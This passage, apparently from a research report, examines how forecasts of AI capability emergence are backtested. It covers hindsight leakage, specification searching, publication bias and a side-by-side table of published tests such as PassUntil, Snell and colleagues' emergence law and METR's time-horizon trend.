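Testing every model with the same tools and prompts can still introduce hindsight if the tools come from after the cut. The older models' scores may then be higher than anyone could have measured at the time, and an ability that seemed absent may already be visible. The analyst can instead give every model the tools available at the cut, which tests whether the method predicts the effect of stronger models. Alternatively, the analyst can give each model the best tools of its own time, in which case the forecast has to cover improvements in tools as well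 as models. Either test is fair if the analyst chooses it beforehand and reports the choice.

### Trying many specifications

Each of these choices multiplies the number of possible backtests. Two metrics, two curves and five cuts already give 20 specifications. Suppose each has a 20% chance of passing by luck, and the results are independent. The chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.8²⁰ = 98.8%

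On average, four of the 20 specifications would pass by luck. Real specifications share models and tasks, so the chance of at least one lucky pass is lower than it would be if all 20 were independent. If the 20 contain only as much variety as five independent ones, that chance is about 67%.

A reported pass is very weak evidence for a forecasting method if the reader doesn't know how many specifications the analyst tried. Suppose a good method passes 80% of the time and a useless one 20%. If the analyst tests a single specification chosen in advance, a pass is four times as likely with a good method as with a useless one. If the analyst runs 20 independent specifications and reports the best, a good method is almost certain to produce a pass, but a useless one also does so 98.8% of the time. The reported pass is then only 1.01 times as likely with a good method, so it is almost no evidence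 that the method is good.

Finance researchers have studied this problem because computers can test millions of trading strategies on the same price history. They often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a risk-free investment, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. Bailey and colleagues calculate that if someone tests ten strategies whose true Sharpe ratio is zero on one year of data, the best will have an expected ratio of 1.57 on that data. With five years of data, the best of 45 such strategies will have an expected ratio of 1.

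They also generated 1,000 days of random prices and searched 8,800 monthly trading rules. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. Although the prices contained no pattern, a standard test that did not account for the search put the chance that the rule's true Sharpe ratio was below zero at less than 1%.

Holding out data does not by itself keep hindsight out of a backtest. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues note in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2014) that researchers can keep trying strategies until one also works on the held-out data. They also cite advice against relying on a hold-out with fewer than 1,000 observations. Backtests of AI forecasts often include only a few dozen models and sometimes hold out just one.

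To measure the problem, the paper proposes picking the best strategy on one part of the data, checking how it ranks on the rest, and repeating this for many divisions of the data. The probability of overfitting is the share of divisions in which the chosen strategy ranks below the median on the rest. If the choice reflects only luck, this should happen about half the time.

An analyst of AI forecasts could split the tasks, though not the models, into two halves, then choose a specification on one half and rank it against the alternatives on the other. This check would still miss luck that affects all the tasks, such as an unusually strong held-out model.

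### When the forecaster remembers the outcome

If a language model makes the forecast instead of a formula, its training data may include the outcome. Developers state a knowledge cutoff date for their models, but Paleka and colleagues warn that these dates are not guarantees. OpenAI gave October 2023 for GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues set the date in the prompt to November 2023, the model correctly gave 15 November as the date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. The answer might have been a guess, since news reports in October had discussed a possible visit.

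Web search can reveal later events too. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to pages from before December 2018, the city's virology institute appeared prominently. Even if the pages were old, their ranking probably reflected what people looked for once the pandemic had begun.

Telling a model to ignore later events does not reliably prevent hindsight, according to studies reviewed in *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own system uses only questions resolved after the model's stated knowledge date, restricts searches to earlier pages, and has a second model filter the results. An audit found later information in 1.37% of the remaining search results. This figure does not cover what the forecasting model itself remembers.

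A model's release date is a safer limit than its stated knowledge date, because its parameters cannot contain information from after that release. In a capability backtest, the analyst could use a forecasting model released before anyone tested the held-out models, and give it only archived documents. However, an older model may be a worse forecaster, so the result might understate how well current models can forecast.

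A person who follows AI cannot unlearn what they have learned since an earlier date. Hiding the names of tasks and models may help, but an expert might still recognise a benchmark from its scores. Even someone who has never seen those scores may expect them to rise because they know that developers began training models to reason at length in 2024.

### A protocol against hindsight

Four rules would close many of these leaks:

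1. **Freeze the specification.** Publish a dated copy before computing any held-out error, and include the elicitation, the baseline and the rule for excluding questions.
2. **Hold out tasks as well as models.** Develop the method on one group of tasks and test it on others, preferably from different benchmarks.
3. **Report every specification tried.** Include the abandoned ones and their results, so that readers can judge how likely a lucky pass was.
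4. **Have someone else do the scoring.** That person keeps the held-out results and scores the final forecasts once. *BAITBENCH* lists repeated queries to the same held-out data as a leak in its own right, because each reply reveals something about the answers.

No protocol can remove what the analyst already knows about the history of AI. Bailey and colleagues make this point about finance, where any experienced researcher knows how markets moved during the test period and may use that knowledge "consciously or not". An AI researcher knows which abilities appeared, roughly when, and which kinds of curve underestimated progress. This knowledge can shape the method long before the researcher freezes a specification. Even a list of every specification tried leaves out the ideas that the researcher rejected without testing because they would obviously have failed. Holding out tasks does not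 help much, since the same models produced the results on all of them.

The only complete remedy for hindsight is to record the forecast and wait for new data. Bailey and colleagues praise two finance researchers, Leinweber and Sisk, who presented an investment strategy at a conference and said they would publish its results on new data six months later.

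## How often published methods pass

No one seems to have published a count of how often capability backtests succeed. Costa's audit of the public record comes closest, but it catalogues measurements of AI progress and does not check which forecasts came true. The record also has too little data for some tests. Of the 62 systems in the audit, only seven have both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon, so a test of whether compute predicts time horizons would have seven models to divide between the fit set and the held-out set.

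It is still possible to compare the individual tests, as long as "pass" has a fixed meaning. For a forecast from the floor, a *strict pass* has four requirements:

- Every model in the fit set scored at the floor.
- The held-out models were stronger or later than those in the fit set.
- The analyst decided what would count as success before seeing the held-out results.
- The method beat the baseline forecast that nothing changes.

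The last requirement means little unless the test also includes tasks that stayed at the floor.

### Tests by other teams

Researchers usually test their own methods. The largest exception is *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind PassUntil, which tested two existing methods on 66 tasks. The logistic scaling law converts a model's loss into a score with a sigmoid, and the broken neural scaling law allows the trend to change partway. The team fitted both to models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters.

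The logistic law's predictions for new training runs were off by an average of 3.56 percentage points. The team's own method, a neural network that uses early scores and the loss on individual tokens, was off by 1.99 points. On model families outside the fit set, both older laws had about four times the error they had on new runs of familiar models. They did so even though the team gave both laws a large advantage by supplying the later checkpoints' actual losses, which a forecaster would have to predict.

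The team also reports a baseline that always predicts the average score in the fit set. The logistic law's error was only 8% lower than the baseline's on MMLU and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but 31% to 52% lower on eight other tests. The broken law did slightly worse than the baseline on MMLU.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) applied Ruan and colleagues' method to 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 77% of the scores missing. The method needs complete scores on a set of standard benchmarks, so the researchers first had to estimate the missing ones. Ruan and colleagues' method did worse than the researchers' own, but they don't consider it weaker in the setting it was designed for. They held out scores at random, so the comparison doesn't test forecasts for stronger models.

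PassUntil's law did poorly in another comparison. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) adds two constants to it:

score = g + (1 − g) × exp(−aC⁻ᵇ − c)

Here C is training compute, g is the score from guessing, and c keeps the score below 100% however much compute a developer uses. The full formula extrapolated more accurately than versions without g, c or both. The researchers apply it only to a "predictable subset" of tasks, then infer scores on the rest, including tasks where the ability has not yet emerged. That inference requires a known relationship between the two groups of tasks, so it may not help with a new task that every model fails.

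*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) estimates a new model's capability by comparing the model's answers with those of older reference models. For models from early 2026 answering science questions, the squared error rose from 0.25 with reference models from late 2025 to 0.47 with models from early 2025 and 10.39 with models from 2023. The method needs the new model's answers, so it cannot forecast a model that does not exist yet.

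### The tests side by side

The table covers tests that held out stronger or later models and excludes forecasts that nobody can score yet. Distances are ratios of training compute unless otherwise noted.

| Method | Type of cut | Fit set at the floor? | Forecast distance | Tasks | Stated criterion | Result | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's coding forecast | Compute, recorded | No | 1,000× | 1 benchmark | None | Close on the group of problems shown, too high on the easiest group | OpenAI |
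| PassUntil | Model size | On some questions | 2.5× | 3 benchmarks | None | Off by 0.05% to 19% of the true rate | Its authors |
| Pass@k laws on Pythia | Compute | No, but scores were low | About 100× on GSM8K | 2 benchmarks | None | Relative error of about 10% at best | Their authors |
| Compute law, Krajewski and colleagues | Compute | No | Up to 6.7× | 12 | None | Average error of 2.0 points | Its authors |
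| Emergence law, Snell and colleagues | Pretraining loss | Yes, with three slight exceptions on GSM8K | 1.9× to 4.3× | 4 | Within 0.1 nats | 4 of 4 at the latest cut, 6 of 16 at earlier cuts | Its authors |
| Capability measures, Ruan and colleagues | Compute | Close to it on 1 of 4 | 75× to 300×, with other scores known | 4 | None | Much lower error than forecasts from compute | Their authors |
| The same formulas on newer models | Recorded | Close to it on 1 of 4 | 4 months, with other scores known | 4 | None | Accurate on all 4 | Their authors |
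| Release-date trend, Pimpale and colleagues | Release date | Close to it on 2 of 6 | Months | 6 | None | Best RMSE of 8.2 points | Its authors |
| Agent forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues | Recorded | No | About a year | 3 | None | Off by 6 and 16 points, and by 0.40 on RE-Bench | Epoch AI supplied the results |
| Score ceilings, Zhang and colleagues | Release date | No | Next period, no extrapolation in compute | 6 | Coverage within 2 points of 98% | 4 of 6 | Their authors |
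| Capability trend, Ho and colleagues | Release date | No | 1 year | General capability | None | Slightly too low | Its authors |
| AI Digest survey | Recorded | Close to it on 1 of 5 | About a year | 5 | None | Off by 0.7 to 20 points, and by 0.03 on RE-Bench | Organisers and Epoch AI |
| METR's time horizon trend | Recorded | No | 9 months | 1 trend | None | Forecast growth of 2.4 times, actual growth of 6 times | METR |
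| Logistic and broken laws | New runs and model families | No | Up to 12 times the model size, with loss known | 66 | None | About 4 times the error on new families | Hu, Pan and colleagues |
| Comparison with older models' answers | Release date | No | Between 2 and 3 years at most, with answers known | Science questions | None | Squared error rose from 0.25 to 10.39 | Its authors |

No test in the table clearly meets all four requirements for a strict pass. The emergence law comes closest, because its fit set was almost entirely at the floor and its held-out models were stronger. But the paper doesn't show that the team chose the 0.1-nat limit before seeing the results. They also compared different formulas for the law on the same four tasks, and the one they use generally predicted best, so it is hard to tell how much the known outcomes influenced the choice. Since all four abilities emerged,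 a forecast of no change was bound to fail.

Other tests fail different requirements. Pimpale and colleagues' recorded forecasts for SWE-Bench Verified and Cybench easily beat a forecast of no change, but scores on both benchmarks were already well above the floor. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* fixed its predictions in advance, but they are not about success on a task.

Few papers state a criterion for success. Most report an error and leave the reader to decide whether it is small enough. In 12 of the 15 rows, the same people made and scored the forecasts.

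Baselines are also rare, and a good one can change how impressive a result looks. On later models, the sigmoid that Zhang and colleagues used had a pinball loss 21% lower than that of a constant ceiling, but only about 1% lower than that of a step function with one ceiling for each range of compute. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from knowing the compute rather than from the shape of the curve.

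### Why 39% is not a pass rate

The figure most likely to be mistaken for a pass rate comes from *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, by Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho. They re-examined results on 46 tasks from an earlier study that had trained models of different sizes on several collections of text. For each task, they looked at whether scores followed a smooth law, such as:

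score = a × exp(cx) + b

Here x is the model's loss on text held out from training, and a, b and c are constants. If the law holds, plotting scores against exp(cx) gives a straight line. Scores on 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, fitted the law closely.

The team sorted the other 28 tasks into five classes. On *inverse* tasks, scores fall as models improve. On *nonmonotonic* tasks, scores change direction, for example by rising and then falling. On *noisy* tasks, they vary erratically around a trend, and on *trendless* tasks, they show no clear pattern. On *breakthrough* tasks, scores stay flat and then rise suddenly, so a sigmoid fits them better than a straight line.

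The 39% figure measures how often a curve fits the scores. The team classified each task using the scores of all the models, including the strongest, so it held out no models and made no forecasts to test. A smooth task could still fail a backtest if the weaker models gave poor estimates of the curve's constants. A breakthrough task could pass if the analyst used a sigmoid and had enough scores from the start of the rise. The true pass rate could therefore be higher or lower than 39%.

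The classes are even less useful when scores are at the floor. A breakthrough task and a trendless task can both look flat in weak models' scores, and an analyst would need stronger models' scores to tell them apart.

A task's class can also depend on how researchers run the experiment. CommonsenseQA had a clean trend in only one of two research projects, and the team also highlighted MMLU and BoolQ. MMLU scores improved in both projects, but the curves differed in shape and noise. BoolQ seemed to have no trend in one project because that project's models covered too narrow a range of loss. The trend was clearer in the other project, which covered a wider range. The team excluded a test of social reasoning because one project's evaluation software had contained wrong answers.

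They describe their result as a finding about current practice, which could improve. In later work, *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and other colleagues found that gradually lowering the learning rate during training reduced the squared error of an extrapolation by 98%, though they were extrapolating pretraining loss rather than task scores.

### What a small tally can show

The emergence law's four successes out of four sound impressive, but they are compatible with a much lower true success rate. If a method passes each independent test with probability p, it passes all n tests with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the lowest success rate compatible with a perfect record at 95% confidence:

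p = 0.05^(1/n)

If a method passes all four of its independent tests, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate is 47%, so a method that fails more than half the time could have produced the same record. At the same confidence level, a method would have to pass 29 independent tests in a row to show a success rate of at least 90%, and 59 to show a rate of at least 95%.

The four tests were also not independent, because they used checkpoints from the same training run. If they were only as informative as two independent tests, the lower limit would be 22%.

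The four successes in six for score ceilings are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 22% to 96%, even if we treat the six benchmarks as independent. Combining this result with the emergence law's would give eight successes in ten, but that figure would have no clear meaning because one test allows an error in loss and the other an error in coverage.

An existing list may make it easier to find enough tasks. Wei and colleagues catalogued 137 emergent abilities in 2022, according to Berti and colleagues. An analyst could use that catalogue to find tasks on which scores rose, but would also need tasks on which scores stayed flat, and nobody has had much reason to list those.

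### Unpublished failures and irreproducible fits

The pass rate among published methods may be too high, because researchers have less reason to write up a method that failed. Suppose 100 teams each test a method, and 30 of the methods pass. If all 30 successful teams publish but only 14 of the other 70 do, 68% of the published methods will have passed, compared with 30% of all the methods tested. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for capability forecasts.

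Selective reporting within a paper can have a similar effect. Krajewski and colleagues compared their compute law with a more flexible formula and published both sets of results. Each formula was more accurate on six of the 12 benchmarks, and the average error was 2.0 percentage points for their law and 2.5 for the alternative. Reporting only the better result on each benchmark would have lowered the average error to 1.5 points, but no forecaster could have known in advance which formula to choose.

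Ho and colleagues also report that including models from before 2023 lowered their estimated rate of progress to 0.42 capability units a year. A forecast at that rate would have underestimated the following year's progress by even more than their main forecast did.

Other researchers often can't check a published fit. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on how AI models improve with scale, most of them about language models. Of these, 45 fitted a numerical law, but only 28 described how they fitted the curve. Only 19 provided analysis code, and 17 provided scores or model checkpoints.

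Most of the surveyed papers did not meaningfully test their scaling law. Those that did mainly checked whether it still held for larger models. Among papers that reported the number of data points behind each law, most used fewer than 50, and the lowest number was four. Many of these laws predict loss, so the survey is only indirect evidence about capability forecasts. But it shows that researchers in a closely related field rarely provide what a replication would need.

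In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a now-famous law for how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data. Li and colleagues report that Besiroglu and colleagues tried to repeat one of the fits but could not recover the published law, and found that the original claims were inconsistent with the described method.

Li and colleagues then fitted similar laws themselves, changing one decision at a time. Every decision they examined affected the result. For example, they trained models with up to 1 billion parameters, and leaving out those above about 100 million greatly shifted the predicted best balance between model size and data. When they ran the fitting program from 4,500 different starting points and kept the best fit, the law often differed more from the published one than when they chose starting points in other ways.

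Some widely discussed forecasts come from curves that nobody has backtested. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues that progress may be levelling off, contrary to METR's exponential trend. The researchers acknowledge that they evaluated their curves only on the data used to fit them, and say the same of METR's original analysis. Their curves also have more adjustable constants, so a close fit is weaker evidence.

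### Pass rates at the floor, by forecast distance

Nearly all the evidence about forecasts from the floor is for distances below about five times the compute, and most of it comes from Snell and colleagues. Their results get worse as the fit set moves further from the emergence point:

| Latest checkpoints removed from the fit set | Tasks predicted within 0.1 nats |
|---|---|
| None | 4 of 4 |
| 1 | 3 of 4 |
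| 2 | 2 of 4 |
| 3 | 0 of 4 |
| 4 | 1 of 4 |

Ten of the 20 fits passed, which suggests that the method becomes unreliable when extrapolated to a few times more compute. This is not a good estimate of a general pass rate, because the fits share tasks and models, and removing checkpoints leaves less data to fit.

The longest successful forecasting distances, from 1.9× in compute on CommonsenseQA to 4.3× on MMLU, would give developers limited warning. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, compute grows 1.9× in about 8 months and 4.3× in about 19 months. The actual warning could be shorter, because developers also find ways to get more capability from the same compute.

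PassUntil's 2.5× test adds little evidence about when an ability will emerge, because the held-out model still scored near zero on two of the benchmarks.

The evidence at longer distances comes from easier problems. The Pythia forecasts reached about 100×, but the weaker models already had measurable success rates given enough attempts. On Ruan and colleagues' Persian questions, models at the cutoff scored close to the floor, but the method used the held-out models' scores on other benchmarks. OpenAI's forecast reached 1,000×, but only for problems that its small models sometimes solved. Snell and colleagues say their results fall far short of that distance, and that high-stakes decisions may need forecasts that far ahead.

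Tests that measure forecast distance in time leave a similar gap. The release-date backtest's headline error averages its error on MATH, where scores rose sharply, with its errors on five other benchmarks, and some survey respondents probably knew that the best FrontierMath score had already risen above the floor. No published test seems to start with scores at the floor and forecast results at ten times the compute without using other scores from the held-out models, so the pass rate at that distance is unknown.
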